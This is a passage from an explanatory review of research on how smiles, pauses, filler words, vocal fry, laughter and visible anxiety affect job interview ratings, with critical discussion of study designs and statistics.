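The way a smile appears and fades also affects the rating. *Effects of Dynamic Attributes of Smiles in Human and Synthetic Faces* (Krumhuber, Manstead and colleagues, 2009) reports two experiments, each with 72 people at Cardiff University. Participants watched three 30-second clips, each showing a different woman listening to an interviewer who made a mildly amusing remark. One woman responded with an authentic-looking smile, another with a fake-looking smile and the third with a neutral face, and the researchers varied which woman showed which expression. The first experiment used computer-generated faces, and the second used film of real women with computer-altered mouths.

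Both smiles lasted four seconds and reached the same strength. The authentic-looking smile took about half a second to form, stayed at its peak for 1.3 seconds and faded over 2.1 seconds. The fake one appeared in 0.13 seconds, stayed at its peak for 3.7 seconds and vanished in 0.17. An earlier study had found that people consider smiles more genuine when they form and fade slowly. The researchers animated only the mouth, so neither smile included the wrinkles around the eyes that often accompany genuine smiles.

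The table shows average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7. The hiring score combines ratings of how suitable the candidate is and how likely they are to be shortlisted and selected. The personal score covers qualities such as friendliness and warmth.

| | Authentic-looking smile | Fake smile | Neutral face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring, computer-generated faces | 4.44 | 3.80 | 3.70 |
| Hiring, real faces | 4.16 | 2.99 | 3.15 |
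| Personal qualities, computer-generated faces | 4.42 | 4.12 | 3.21 |
| Personal qualities, real faces | 4.36 | 3.37 | 2.70 |

The authentic-looking smile produced significantly better hiring scores than the fake smile or the neutral face in both experiments. The fake smile made women seem friendlier than the neutral face did, but it did not significantly improve their hiring scores. Krumhuber and colleagues suggest that putting on a smile may be better than staying neutral, but their results support this only for likability, not for hiring.

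These experiments are the clearest evidence that a smile can raise hiring ratings, because only the mouth changed between versions of the same face. However, they tested a situation that favours smiling, since most people would expect a candidate to smile at a joke. The raters were students, and each experiment showed them only three candidates, all women, who did not speak.

*Smiles in Profiles* (2022) found a similar pattern in borrowers' photographs on an online lending site. After adjustment for other observable characteristics, borrowers with a genuine smile collected about $15 more a day than those without a smile. A fake smile made no significant difference. An image model classified the smiles as genuine or fake, so the finding depends on the model's accuracy. The model had only still photographs, so it could not use the speed of the smile.

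Candidates may find it hard to follow advice to smile more. Frauendorfer and Schmid Mast cite an experiment by Peeters and Lievens (2006) in which applicants told to make a good impression used no more positive nonverbal behaviour than applicants told to be honest. Those who do smile more may produce the quick, fixed smiles that did not improve hiring scores in Krumhuber's experiments.

### Does the candidate's sex matter?

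Evidence is mixed on whether people judge the same behaviour differently in men and women. Levine (1998), in *Implicit self-presentational goals and nonverbal behavior*, filmed mock interviews with students and identified how the most and least likable applicants behaved. Men and women then learned to reproduce these patterns while giving the same scripted interview. The patterns' effect on ratings of performance, competence and likability depended on whether a man or a woman performed them. But the performers may also have differed in other ways, such as how naturally they acted.

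Frauendorfer and Schmid Mast report that in Levine and Feldman (2002), interviewers liked women more when the women made more eye contact, but liked men less when the men did. The study shares authors and measures with Levine's earlier work, so the two results may come partly from the same interviews.

Renier and colleagues transferred identical movements onto men's and women's faces, which removed differences in acting. The benefit of being expressive did not differ significantly between men and women for competence, warmth or overall impression. Among the Swiss candidates, for example, being expressive raised the overall impression by 1.43 points for women and 1.27 for men. In Shinya's experiment, looking away from the camera lowered women's ratings for intimacy more than men's, but its effect on hireability did not differ significantly by sex. The study had six candidates of each sex,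 so it could easily have missed a difference.

The candidate's sex may therefore affect how much people like certain behaviour more than it affects whether they would hire the person. Levine's results for competence and interview performance suggest that it sometimes affects both. The tests with generated videos cannot settle this because they used only one combination of cues and did not vary the job.

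Culture can also change the effect. In Renier's experiment, being expressive improved the overall impression less for Indian candidates than for Swiss ones, mainly because observers were less critical of unexpressive Indian candidates. *Be Careful Where You Smile* compared how people in different cultures judge smiling faces and found that smiling has negative associations in some places. It did not study interviews, and most participants were university students.

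### Measuring a smile

These findings show that a single number can misrepresent a candidate's smiling. An observer who counted smiles or timed them from start to finish would record no difference between Krumhuber's two smiles. Software that averaged the strength of the smile across the four seconds would score the fake smile higher, although raters preferred the authentic-looking one. If each smile forms and fades at a steady rate, the fake smile averages about 96% of its peak strength and the authentic-looking one only 67%, so the fake smile would score over 40% higher.

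An average also doesn't show when a candidate smiled. Suppose two candidates for a reporting job each smile for 10% of a ten-minute interview. The first smiles during the greeting and the goodbye, and the second while explaining why a story had to be withdrawn. Ruben's results suggest that the first would do better.

Combining data from applicants for different jobs can completely hide the effect of smiling. If smiling correlates with ratings at .20 for 100 sales applicants and at −.20 for 100 reporter applicants, and the two groups otherwise have similar scores, the correlation for all 200 will be about zero. An analyst could conclude that smiling is irrelevant even though it matters for both jobs.

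Some researchers ask raters to take context into account. In *Automated Analysis and Prediction of Job Interview Performance* (2015), a study of mock interviews with students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, raters judged, among other things, whether the candidate smiled "appropriately". Raters can notice when a smile comes at an odd moment, but their answers also depend on what they consider appropriate, and they may be more generous to a candidate they already like.

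The alternative is to record when each smile occurs and how it forms, which requires much more data. At the average rate in Tescari and Bangerter's clips, an applicant would smile about eight times in ten minutes. Sorting those smiles by type (authentic-looking or fake) and timing (start, middle or end) would create six categories with, on average, little more than one smile in each. That is too few to describe one candidate's habits reliably, so researchers would need longer recordings or several interviews with the same person.

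## Do pauses, filler words and tone of voice change the rating?

Candidates who stay silent for longer before answering tend to get lower hireability ratings, and listeners rate an answer full of filler words lower than the same answer without them. Listeners also prefer an ordinary voice to a creaky one, and people rate a candidate's pitch for a job more highly when they hear it than when they read the transcript. Only the findings on pauses and laughter come from full interviews. The rest come from people who heard a single sentence or a short speech.

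### Why people hesitate

A speaker has to decide what to say and find the words before pronouncing them, and has to stop or stall if this isn't done in time. *Using uh and um in spontaneous speaking* (Clark and Fox Tree, 2002) gives examples from recorded British conversations of speakers hesitating while they search for a word, correct a name or work out how to answer a question.

Interview questions about past behaviour also require candidates to search their memory. Brosy (2019), in *A Glimpse into Social Interactions in the Selection Interview*, had 83 people watch recordings of their own mock interviews and comment on them. Sixty per cent mentioned trouble finding an example, and 49% trouble finding words or phrasing their answers. About a third had been afraid of finding no answer. Only 17% mentioned playing for time, for instance by repeating the question or saying "uh".

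Some researchers treat filler words as a symptom of trouble speaking, and others think speakers use them to stop people interrupting. Clark and Fox Tree argue that "uh" and "um" are ordinary English words, with "uh" meaning that a short delay is coming and "um" a longer one. In conversations containing 3,904 of these fillers, a further delay followed "um" 61% of the time and "uh" 29% of the time. Speakers also used the two words much as they did in conversation when they left messages on answering machines, where nobody could interrupt.

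Clark and Fox Tree took the idea from an experiment by Smith and Clark (1993), in which 25 students each answered 40 general knowledge questions. Students took an average of 8.8 seconds to answer when they said "um", 2.7 seconds when they said "uh" and 2.2 seconds when they used no filler. They seem to have sensed, before finding an answer, how long the search would take.

These results could also fit the symptom view, if serious trouble tends to produce "um" and slight trouble "uh". *Um, there's timing information in Switchboard?*, a post on the blog Language Log, contrasts the theory with a 2005 paper by O'Connell and Kowal, who questioned whether the two sounds signal a delay at all. The effect on listeners is also disputed. According to *Why Um Helps Auditory Word Recognition*, several studies suggest that people recognise a word faster after a filler, but the extra time may help them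 rather than the "um" itself.

In an interview, the alternative to "um" is often silence. Clark and Fox Tree note that an unexplained pause can suggest that a speaker is distracted or has abandoned the answer, while "um" signals that more is coming. But "um" also shows that the speaker is having difficulty. *The Role of Fillers* (2010) cites research in which disfluencies affected how certain, honest and comfortable with the topic a speaker seemed. An "um" can therefore help an interviewer follow the answer but still lower their opinion of the candidate.

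### Silence before an answer

Brosy and colleagues timed how long each of the 62 applicants in the Swiss recordings stayed silent before answering four questions, which gave them 248 delays. The questions had the same form and asked for a situation in which the applicant had shown skill in communication, persuasion, organization or stress management. If an applicant said "um" or repeated part of the question and then fell silent again, the researchers counted the silences but not the speech between them.

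In everyday conversation, about 85% of speaker changes involve a gap or overlap of less than a second. The applicants' silences averaged 3.8 seconds per question and ranged from 0.1 to 35 seconds. In about 60% of cases, applicants began their answer after the first pause, which averaged 1.9 seconds. Otherwise they said something else first, most often a filler or a word such as "well", and then usually paused for longer.

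Questions like these invite a story, and applicants gave some kind of narrative 83% of the time, about either a single event or something they had done repeatedly. Otherwise they described themselves or offered an opinion, as in "I'm good at handling stress." Each extra second of silence raised the odds of a non-narrative answer by 21%.

If 17% of answers contain no narrative, a 21% increase in the odds of this raises the share to about 20%, an increase of about 3 percentage points rather than 21. The increase per second was smaller for longer delays.

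Brosy and colleagues suggest that applicants search for an example, feel they are taking too long and start talking without one. Applicants openly admitted that they could not answer in only one of the 248 responses.

A candidate who answers without telling a story may still have the relevant experience. In one experiment in Brosy's thesis, the interviewer used prepared follow-up questions to prompt 29 participants in mock interviews, and the share of questions they answered with a story rose from 62% to 85%.

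### What the silence costs

The professional recruiters rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they recommended hiring each applicant. Applicants who were silent for longer in total before their four answers tended to receive lower average ratings (r = −.38). With 62 people, the 95% interval runs from about −.58 to −.14, so the relationship could be anywhere from weak to strong.

Applicants who paused for longer may also have given worse answers. To allow for this, Brosy and colleagues controlled for 15 other measures, including personality, mental ability, self-rated communication skills, answer length and whether the answers contained stories. Each extra second of silence was still associated with a rating 0.45 points lower.

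The standard deviation of total silence was 12.73 seconds, or about 3.2 seconds per question. A candidate who was silent for 12.73 seconds longer would get a rating about 5.7 points lower (12.73 seconds × 0.45 points per second). Ratings had a standard deviation of 19 points, so if they followed a bell curve, this would move a candidate from the middle of the group to about the 38th percentile, a drop of about seven places among 62 applicants.

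The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval of about 1.6 to 9.8 points. Even that interval may be too narrow because the model uses 16 predictors for only 62 people. In a group this small, 16 measures unrelated to the ratings would account for about 26% of the variation. With so little data, leaving out a few controls could change the result considerably.

A few very slow applicants may also have had a large influence on the result. Total silence averaged 15.2 seconds, only slightly more than its standard deviation, which usually means that most values are low and a few are very high. One table in the paper instead gives a standard deviation of 5.34 seconds, which would make the drop in rating only 2.4 points. The larger figure is more likely to be right, because the average reported with it matches four silences of 3.8 seconds each.

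The simple correlation of −.38 avoids the problem of too many predictors, but it cannot separate the effect of the silence from that of the answer's quality. The controls separate them only partly, because they record whether an applicant told a story, not how good it was. A better test would play the same recorded answer to different recruiters, with the silence before it edited to last one second for some and six seconds for others.

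In the same model, applicants who answered one more of the four questions with a story were rated about 5.3 points higher, enough to offset the drop associated with about 12 seconds of silence. A candidate who can find a good example by thinking for another three seconds would therefore probably do better to wait. However, both figures come from the same small sample, and longer silences led to a story less often.

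Brosy and colleagues recorded the filler words that applicants used before answering but did not test whether these affected the ratings. They also did not study pauses in the middle of an answer.

### Filler words in a fixed answer

*The Effect of Vocal Fillers on Credibility, Communication Competence, and Likeability*, by Gikas and Sutcliffe at California Polytechnic State University, compared ratings of the same interview answer with and without fillers. A man and a woman each recorded two versions of an answer about why they wanted a marketing job at Google, one with no fillers and one with 18, including "um", "uh", "like", "so" and "you know". The researchers randomly assigned 145 people to hear one of the four recordings and rate the speaker from 1 to 7.

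| Rating | No fillers | Many fillers | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication competence | 5.93 | 3.99 | 1.7 |
| Professional credibility | 6.00 | 4.32 | 1.5 |
| Personal credibility | 5.43 | 4.66 | 0.7 |
| Likeability | 5.49 | 4.79 | 0.7 |

Here d is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. Fillers had the largest effects on how competent and professional the speakers seemed, and smaller effects on likeability and personal credibility, which covers qualities such as honesty and integrity.

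The researchers assigned the recordings at random, so the lower scores must come from differences between the recordings. But the script has 11 uses of "uh" or "um" in just under 200 words, more than twice the rate in Clark and Fox Tree's conversations. It also has seven other fillers, a repeated word and several trailing pauses. The experiment compares this with perfectly fluent speech, so it can't show what happens when a candidate says "um" three times instead of six. Gikas and Sutcliffe themselves cite a review by Duvall and colleagues (2014), which concluded that the most effective speakers use some fillers.

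The speakers also read their fillers from a script. In spontaneous speech, a filler usually comes where the speaker is searching for what to say, and listeners may find a misplaced filler odd or irritating. With only two speakers, the result could also depend on how well they acted.

To rate communication competence, listeners judged whether the speaker seemed "well-spoken" and "aware of their language", so the ratings partly measure whether they noticed the fillers. Many of the listeners were students, mostly from communication courses, where they may have learned to avoid fillers. Nobody asked the listeners whether they would hire the speaker. The experiment is good evidence that very frequent fillers make a speaker seem less professional, but it provides little evidence of how much ordinary disfluency hurts a candidate in an interview.

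Men gave speakers who used fillers lower scores than women did, and Gikas and Sutcliffe's abstract reports this as men judging fillers more harshly. However, the effect of fillers did not differ significantly between male and female listeners, so the men may have been stricter raters in general.

### Laughing alone and laughing together

Laughter is another vocal cue, and this one has been studied in real hiring. For a thesis, Brosy recorded 80 job interviews at two organizations in French-speaking Switzerland. Each interview had two or three recruiters, who afterwards rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they recommended hiring the applicant. These recommendations only partly predicted later job offers, with a correlation of .56.

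Applicants who more often laughed alone got lower recommendations (−.34), while those who more often joined in laughter that a recruiter had started got higher ones (.26). Brosy suggests that recruiters may take solitary laughter as a sign of nervousness or immaturity, or that the applicant may be laughing at a joke that nobody else found funny.

These correlations are adjusted for the total amount of laughter in each interview, which makes them hard to interpret separately. When the total is held constant, the more an applicant laughs alone, the less laughter is shared. After the adjustment, applicants' solitary laughter correlated at −.86 with the number of shared episodes, so the negative result for laughing alone and the positive one for shared episodes (.29) are largely the same finding.

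The recruiters may also have laughed more with applicants they already liked. How often recruiters started shared laughter was more closely related to their recommendations (.42) than how often applicants joined in. Brosy cites a study by Adelswärd (1989) in which applicants who were offered a job had shared more laughter in the interview than those who were not. Neither study shows that joining in would improve an applicant's chances.

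### Creaky voices

Vocal fry is a low, creaky sound that people make when their vocal folds vibrate irregularly, often at the end of a sentence. Research from around 2010 found it in many young American women, and commentators disagreed about whether it made them sound authoritative or immature.

For *Vocal Fry May Undermine the Success of Young Women*, Anderson, Klofstad and colleagues (2014) coached seven women and seven men to speak with vocal fry. Each recorded "Thank you for considering me for this opportunity" once normally and once with vocal fry. The researchers recruited 800 American adults online, half of them women, to listen to the seven pairs of recordings from either the women or the men. For each pair, listeners chose which recording sounded more educated, competent, trustworthy and attractive, and which version of the speaker they would hire.

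Listeners chose the normal voice significantly more often on all five questions, for both male and female speakers. The 261 listeners who had hired or fired people responded much like the others. Older listeners were somewhat harsher about competence than those aged 18 to 33, but the younger group also preferred the normal voice.

A forced choice shows which voice people prefer but not by how much. If every listener would rate the normal voice 6.1 out of 10 and the creaky voice 6.0, all of them would choose the normal voice, although the difference would hardly matter in an interview. Hearing the two recordings side by side also draws attention to the creak, whereas an interviewer hears each candidate in only one voice. As Anderson and colleagues acknowledge, people imitating vocal fry may also sound unnatural in other ways.

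The title emphasizes young women because the preference for the normal voice was stronger when the speakers were female. But the speaker's sex accounted for only about 0.8% of the variation in hiring choices. The comparison also depends on seven women and seven men, and the women may have been less convincing imitators. Hundreds of listeners don't solve this problem, because they all heard the same few speakers.

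Listeners' hiring choices were most closely related to which voice they found more trustworthy, and Anderson and colleagues conclude that vocal fry hurts candidates mainly by making them seem untrustworthy. However, the four judgements other than hiring, including trustworthiness, together accounted for 87% of the variation in hiring choices. Listeners may have formed one general preference that shaped all five judgements, as with the halo effect in judgements of video clips.

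Yuasa (2010) found that 175 American students had generally favourable impressions of vocal fry, but they heard only one woman. Anderson and colleagues used more speakers and a wider range of listeners, which makes their design stronger. It is reasonable to conclude that Americans in 2014 generally preferred a normal voice to imitated vocal fry. Neither study shows how much a natural creak affects the rating of a whole interview.

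### Hearing a pitch or reading it

If tone of voice adds something to the words, people should judge a candidate differently when they hear a speech than when they read it. Schroeder and Epley (2015), in *The Sound of Intellect*, filmed 18 business students at the University of Chicago explaining why their preferred employer should hire them. They asked 162 visitors to a science museum to imagine being the employer. Each visitor either watched one of the videos, listened to only its audio or read its transcript.

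| Rating | Video | Sound only | Transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intellect (−5 to 5) | 1.09 | 0.91 | −0.70 |
| General impression (0 to 10) | 5.98 | 5.69 | 4.78 |
| Likelihood of hiring (0 to 10) | 4.46 | 4.34 | 3.06 |

Visitors who heard a pitch thought the candidate was more intelligent, competent and thoughtful than visitors who read the same words did (d = 0.60), and they were more willing to hire him or her (d = 0.40). The 95% interval for the difference in willingness to hire runs from 0.22 to 2.34 points, so the benefit could be small or large.

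Spoken language often looks clumsy on paper, which could have made the transcripts seem worse. Schroeder and Epley therefore also had people read aloud pitches that candidates had composed in writing. These pitches also got better ratings when read aloud, whether or not the readers were trained actors. In another version, professional recruiters, who came from Fortune 500 companies according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Sound of Intellect*, also gave better ratings when they heard a pitch.

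The candidates did not expect this result. The business students predicted no clear difference between spoken and written pitches, and a separate group of 40 job seekers expected written pitches to do better.

Seeing the candidates did not detectably change the average ratings, as in Shinya's experiment when candidates looked at the camera. However, individual ratings can change even when the average does not. If video raises the ratings of half the candidates by one point and lowers the rest by one point, the average stays the same but the ranking may change.

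The experiment compares hearing with reading, so it does not show which kind of voice is best. Schroeder and Epley believe that changes in pitch, or intonation, are especially important. In related experiments, they asked actors to read a speech either as if they were the real speaker or with little feeling. The second group sounded more monotonous, and listeners judged them less thoughtful. These actors may also have changed their speed and loudness, so pitch may not be the only reason.

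### What a speaker can change

Speakers can partly control their intonation and vocal fry. The actors flattened their speech on request, and Anderson's 14 speakers learned to produce vocal fry with a little practice. Stopping a long-standing habit during a stressful interview may be harder, but neither study tested that.

Clark and Fox Tree argue that speakers have some control over "uh" and "um", even though they rarely notice using them. But a candidate who suppresses an "um" still needs time to think and may fall silent instead. No study here compares a silent pause with a filler of the same length, so there is no good evidence on which lowers a candidate's rating more.

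Preparation should help with this, but an experiment by Brosy with 83 participants offers only partial support. Before a mock interview, some participants learned which skills the questions would cover, and others received fuller information. Both groups gave fewer vague accounts of what they usually do than people given no information, but they did not clearly tell more stories. The experiment measured the content of the answers, not the pauses before them. For people who stutter, a pause or repetition may have nothing to do with preparation.

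The sound of a candidate's voice also depends on equipment. *Replication of Superficial Auditory (Dis)fluency Biases Higher-Level Social Judgment* (Barnstone, 2025) describes an experiment by Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2025) in which people rated a job candidate more favourably when the recording was clear than when it was distorted but still understandable.

Average pitch is much harder to change because it depends largely on the length and thickness of the vocal folds. In Anderson's recordings, the women's normal voices averaged 204 hertz (vibrations per second) and the men's averaged 124. Speaking in vocal fry lowered the women's average by only 17 hertz, about a fifth of the difference between the sexes.

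Anderson and colleagues cite research in which people with lower-pitched voices seemed more dominant and were more successful at obtaining leadership positions, but this does not show that a lower voice improves an interview rating. They also cite Fraccaro and colleagues (2013) as evidence that listeners find a voice less attractive when a woman deliberately lowers her pitch or a man raises his. A woman who follows advice to speak in a deeper voice could therefore sound worse to an interviewer.

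## Do visible signs of stress lower the rating?

Candidates who look anxious get clearly lower interview ratings, while those who say they feel anxious get only slightly lower ones. One likely reason is that people show anxiety in different ways, which makes it hard for observers to detect. There is little evidence that candidates who feel anxious in an interview do worse at work.

### Feeling anxious and looking anxious

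Interview anxiety can mean what a candidate feels, what the candidate does as a result, or how anxious the candidate looks to others. Researchers measure the feeling with questionnaires, the behaviour by counting or timing it on video, and the appearance by asking interviewers or other judges.

*Influence of Vocal and Verbal Cues on Ratings of Interview Anxiety* (Miller, Gayfer and Powell, 2018) uses the lens model to connect a candidate's anxiety, the cues the candidate shows, and the interviewer's rating of that anxiety. A candidate may fidget from anxiety without the interviewer noticing, and an interviewer may take poor posture as a sign of anxiety when the candidate always sits that way.

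*Meta-Analysis of the Relation Between Interview Anxiety and Interview Performance* (Powell, Stanley and Brown, 2018) combined 30 studies in which candidates reported their own anxiety and interviewers rated their performance. The average correlation was −.19. If we split 100 candidates at the median as before, about 28 of the 50 more anxious ones would be in the lower half of the ratings, compared with 25 by chance.

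Candidates who know they did badly may afterwards report more anxiety, which would produce a negative correlation even if anxiety did no harm. Powell and colleagues therefore compared studies that measured anxiety before the interview with studies that measured it afterwards. They report that the correlation depended on the anxiety measure and on whether the interview was real or mock, but they do not list timing as a factor. The difference between real and mock interviews is a reason for caution because, as McCarthy et al. (2021) point out, nearly all research on interview anxiety has used scenarios or laboratory studies, often with students.

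Looking anxious correlates much more strongly with ratings (−.64 in Tescari and Bangerter's mock interviews) than feeling anxious does (−.19). If feeling anxious lowered ratings only by making candidates look anxious, feeling and looking anxious would have to correlate at about .30, since .30 × −.64 is about −.19. This is a rough calculation from different groups of people, but it suggests that anxiety is only partly visible. In mock interviews with 31 people, observers' ratings of stress correlated even more weakly with the interviewees' own ratings, at .145 across 223 answers.

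### Which behaviours give anxiety away?

Feiler and Powell (2016) looked for behaviour that links candidates' anxiety to interviewers' impressions of them. *Why interviewers rate anxious candidates harshly* (Jarrett, 2016) describes their study of 119 Canadian students preparing for job placements. Eighteen interviewers from the placement service conducted mock interviews of about ten minutes. After each interview, the student reported their own anxiety, and the interviewer scored the student's apparent anxiety and performance. Other people coded the students' behaviour from video and rated their personalities.

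| Behaviour | Went with feeling anxious | Went with looking anxious to the interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Slower speech | Yes | Yes |
| Longer pauses before answering | Yes | No |
| Fewer hand gestures | Yes | No |
| Less nodding | Yes | No |
| Licking or biting the lips | No | Yes |
| Shifting the body | No | Yes |

Slower speech was the only behaviour that both correlated with students' anxiety and made them look anxious. The interviewers seem to have missed three other signs and misread two. However, all these relationships were weak, and the researchers examined many cues, so some of the results in the table could be due to chance.

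In these interviews, students who felt more anxious got lower performance ratings (r = −.32, according to Miller and colleagues). With 119 students, the 95% interval runs from about −.47 to −.15, so the result is compatible with the pooled −.19.

General impressions explained the lower ratings better than single behaviours did. Anxious students came across as less assertive and less warm, and among students who seemed equally assertive and warm, anxiety made much less difference to the rating. Feiler and Powell conclude that candidates should worry less about nervous tics and more about seeming assertive and warm.

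That advice goes further than the evidence. A student who cannot think of a good example may sound hesitant and also give an answer that deserves a lower score. If so, practising an assertive manner would not help much, but preparing examples would. Preparation might also help with slow speech, as Jarrett suggests, though the study did not test this.

### Why stress is hard to read from outside

Jarrett notes that anxiety may make one person quiet and still while another fidgets and talks fast. If it slows half of candidates by 20 words a minute and speeds up the other half by the same amount, the average speaking rate does not change, and a study that compares averages will show no effect.

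Much of an interviewee's anxiety is invisible to the interviewer. In *Understanding interview anxiety*, Powell and Bonaccio report how 104 interviewees described their anxiety. Some mentioned signs an interviewer could hear, such as a shaky voice or many filler words. Others mentioned a racing heart, cold hands, a blank mind or the thought that they were doing badly.

In *Nonverbal Behaviors “Speak” Relational Messages of Dominance, Trust, and Composure*, Burgoon, Wang and colleagues (2021) recorded 379 players at eight universities in a group game in which two or three members of each group were secretly spies. Players rated how nervous the others seemed, and software measured the players' faces, head movements and voices to look for signs that people might miss.

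Players who seemed nervous moved their heads less and took fewer and shorter turns to speak. They also tended to speak more softly, but this result was not statistically significant. Their average pitch was not significantly higher, although many people expect a nervous voice to rise. The evidence that their voices varied less is mixed. Variation in pitch was not significantly linked to nervousness, but an exploratory analysis found less variation on 18 of 52 vocal measures. Chance alone would produce two or three significant results among 52, so at least some of this reduction is probably real, even though many of the measures overlap.

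The relationships were weak. The number of turns a player took had a coefficient of −0.06 for nervousness, compared with 0.34 for dominance. The game also differs from an interview, because a nervous player could stay quiet, while a candidate has to answer. The players judged how nervous someone seemed, so the results do not show how nervous people behave.

Research on anxiety outside interviews adds little. In *Decoding anxiety*, Smrke, Mlakar and colleagues (2024) searched for studies published since 2012 on signs of anxiety that ordinary devices can record. Only 33 met their criteria, including two on facial expression or gaze and five on speech or language. Researchers had tested most of the signs only once, and the results for the rest often conflicted.

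The findings on voice give developers little they could safely build on. In a study of 28 people, higher pitch was associated with social anxiety disorder in men but not in women. In another study, of 69 people, more anxious participants spoke for less time in their own words but for longer when reading a script. A system that treated short answers as a sign of anxiety might therefore work for one task and fail for another.

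Candidates who looked more stressed in job interviews tended to get lower hireability ratings in a study by Finnerty and colleagues (2016). The study also compared people's impressions of stress with electrodermal activity, a measure of how well the skin conducts electricity, which changes with sweating. The skin measurements had no significant relationship with how stressed candidates looked. Some visible and audible cues were related to looking stressed, but they predicted it poorly.

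The judges may still have seen real stress. Skin conductance rises with sweating, which excitement and effort can also cause, and Smrke and colleagues found conflicting results. Skin conductance was higher in people with more social anxiety in one study, but lower in students who felt more anxious during a maths exam in another. When a sensor reading doesn't match a judge's impression of stress, there is no good way to tell which is right.

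### What happens when only the signs of anxiety change?

A weak answer can make a candidate look anxious and also lower the rating, so correlations cannot show whether interviewers penalize signs of anxiety themselves. *Psychology experiment reveals the impact of anxious nonverbal behavior* (Dolan, 2023) describes an experiment in which Mastrella and colleagues had actors perform the same script in two ways. In the anxious version, the actors more often avoided eye contact, touched themselves (on the neck, for example) and moved their legs. The researchers showed the videos to 823 people with management experience, who rated the candidate for a particular job.

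The anxious version scored about 3.5 out of 5, and the calmer one just over 4. Raters who thought the candidate was anxious also thought the candidate was less competent, which partly explained the lower scores. Perceived warmth did not explain them, unlike in Feiler and Powell's study. Assertiveness and competence are closely related impressions, so the two studies agree better on that point.

The experiment provides good evidence that looking anxious lowers a rating even when the answers are equally good, but it does not show which behaviour was responsible. Looking away could alone account for much of the difference, because Shinya's evaluators strongly marked down candidates who looked away from the camera. The actors also displayed the signs people usually associate with anxiety, whereas Feiler and Powell's anxious students mostly slowed down and moved less. A candidate who shows anxiety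 as those students did might lose less than half a point, or lose the half point for a different reason.

The penalty also seems to apply when interviewers can only hear the candidate. Jeske, Shultz and Owen (2018), in *Perceived interviewee anxiety and performance*, had professional actors vary the signs of anxiety in telephone interviews. These signs affected hireability ratings independently of how anxious listeners thought the candidate was. Listeners may therefore mark down an anxious voice without recognizing it as anxious.

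Miller and colleagues tested real rather than acted speech, using two women's interviews from Feiler and Powell's mock interviews. Interviewers had scored both women 60 out of 100, but one had rated her own anxiety at 1.47 out of 5 and the other at 3.63. In the larger of two experiments, 411 students each heard part of one interview, read a transcript of it, or read a transcript without "um" and "ah". They rated the woman's anxiety and performance from 1 to 5.

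| Version | Anxiety, calm woman | Anxiety, anxious woman | Performance, calm woman | Performance, anxious woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 2.82 | 3.75 | 3.40 | 2.16 |
| Transcript | 3.59 | 3.98 | 2.42 | 1.75 |
| Transcript without "um" and "ah" | 3.05 | 3.58 | 2.69 | 1.75 |

Students who read the transcripts could not hear a shaky or quiet voice, but they still thought the anxious woman was more anxious and had performed much worse. Some pointed to scattered thoughts, short answers and questions she could not answer. The researchers had expected the differences to disappear in the transcripts.

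Removing 24 fillers from the anxious woman's transcript made her seem less anxious but did not improve her performance rating. This suggests that the students were responding largely to what she said. However, the experiment cannot separate anxiety from ability, because it compares only two people and the anxious one may have given worse answers. The two women had different live interviewers, and the anxious woman's score from hers was no lower than the other woman's. That could be because the live interviewers were trained and the students were not, or because one interviewer was more generous.

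### Do anxious candidates do worse at work?

Marking down anxious candidates would make sense if they turned out to be worse employees. Powell and Bonaccio describe a study of 215 applicants for residence assistant jobs, 114 of whom were hired. Supervisors and students later rated how well those hired handled administration and dealt with people.

| Rated by | Administration and job knowledge | Dealing with people |
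|---|---|---|
| Supervisors | .05 | .08 |
| Students | −.03 | .05 |

These four correlations with interview anxiety are all close to zero. If all 114 employees received ratings, the 95% interval around each correlation extends nearly .2 in either direction, which allows for a small effect but rules out a strong negative one.

Zhang, Powell and Bonaccio (2022), in *The role of fear of negative evaluation in interview anxiety*, followed 128 job applicants into temporary work placements. The applicants reported their anxiety after the interview and halfway through the placement, and supervisors rated their performance at the end. Interview anxiety was again almost unrelated to performance.

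Zhang and colleagues found that the relationship with anxiety was no different in jobs where other people constantly judge the employee. They were testing a possibility raised in the University of Guelph's *Are Job Interviews Missing the Boat?*, a description of a research project, that anxiety might still matter in such jobs.

A candidate who is anxious in the interview may nevertheless also feel anxious sometimes in the job. Zhang and colleagues found that people who fear negative evaluation tend to be more anxious in both situations. But anxiety at work was also almost unrelated to performance, so expecting it would not justify a lower score.

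The main weakness of both studies is that employers can rate the performance only of people they hire. If interviewers mark down anxious applicants, those who still get the job may have unusual strengths, such as more experience, that make up for any harm anxiety does. The correlation between anxiety and performance among employees could then be zero even if anxiety would hurt performance among all applicants. The average correlation between anxiety and interview ratings is only −.19, so this selection is probably too weak to hide a large effect, but it could hide a small one.

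Feiler and Powell warn that employers may reject qualified people because they seem anxious. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Sound of Employability*, they recommend that interviewers build rapport at the start, treat the interview as a conversation and focus on the content of the answers. The first suggestion has a drawback, because Swider's team found that impressions from small talk influenced the scores for the first few questions.

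Both studies of job performance also measured how anxious people felt, but interviewers respond mainly to how anxious they look. An employer hiring someone to calm angry customers has some reason to care whether that person looks tense. But the employer would first need to know whether people who look tense in an interview also look tense with customers, and neither study tested that.

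## Do the same cues predict how well a person does the job?

In the available studies, the same cues predict job performance only weakly. A combined measure of managers' vocal cues correlated at about .2 with supervisors' ratings of the managers' work, but such ratings may partly reflect how much a supervisor likes an employee. A Swiss study instead counted what new employees achieved and found no detectable relationship between recruiters' ratings and those results. Applicants who talked more made a better impression on the recruiters but tended to achieve less.

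### Supervisors' ratings of managers

DeGroot and Motowidlo (1999), in *Why visual and vocal interview cues can affect interviewers' judgments*, used videotaped interviews with 60 managers in utility companies and 110 in a news-publishing company. They calculated a vocal composite score from pitch, variation in pitch, speaking rate, pauses and variation in loudness, and a visual composite score from physical attractiveness, smiling, gaze, hand movement and body orientation.

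Among the utility managers, the vocal composite correlated at .18 with supervisors' ratings of job performance. The table shows the results for the news-publishing managers.

| | Interviewers' judgements | Supervisors' performance ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Vocal composite | .20 | .20 |
| Visual composite | .21 | .14 |

If 100 managers were split at the median on both vocal scores and performance ratings, a correlation of .20 would put about 28 of the 50 with higher vocal scores in the upper half for performance. In lens model terms, interviewers relied on the voice about as much as its link with rated performance justified. They seem to have relied on visual cues slightly more than was justified, but 110 people are too few to establish a difference between .21 and .14.

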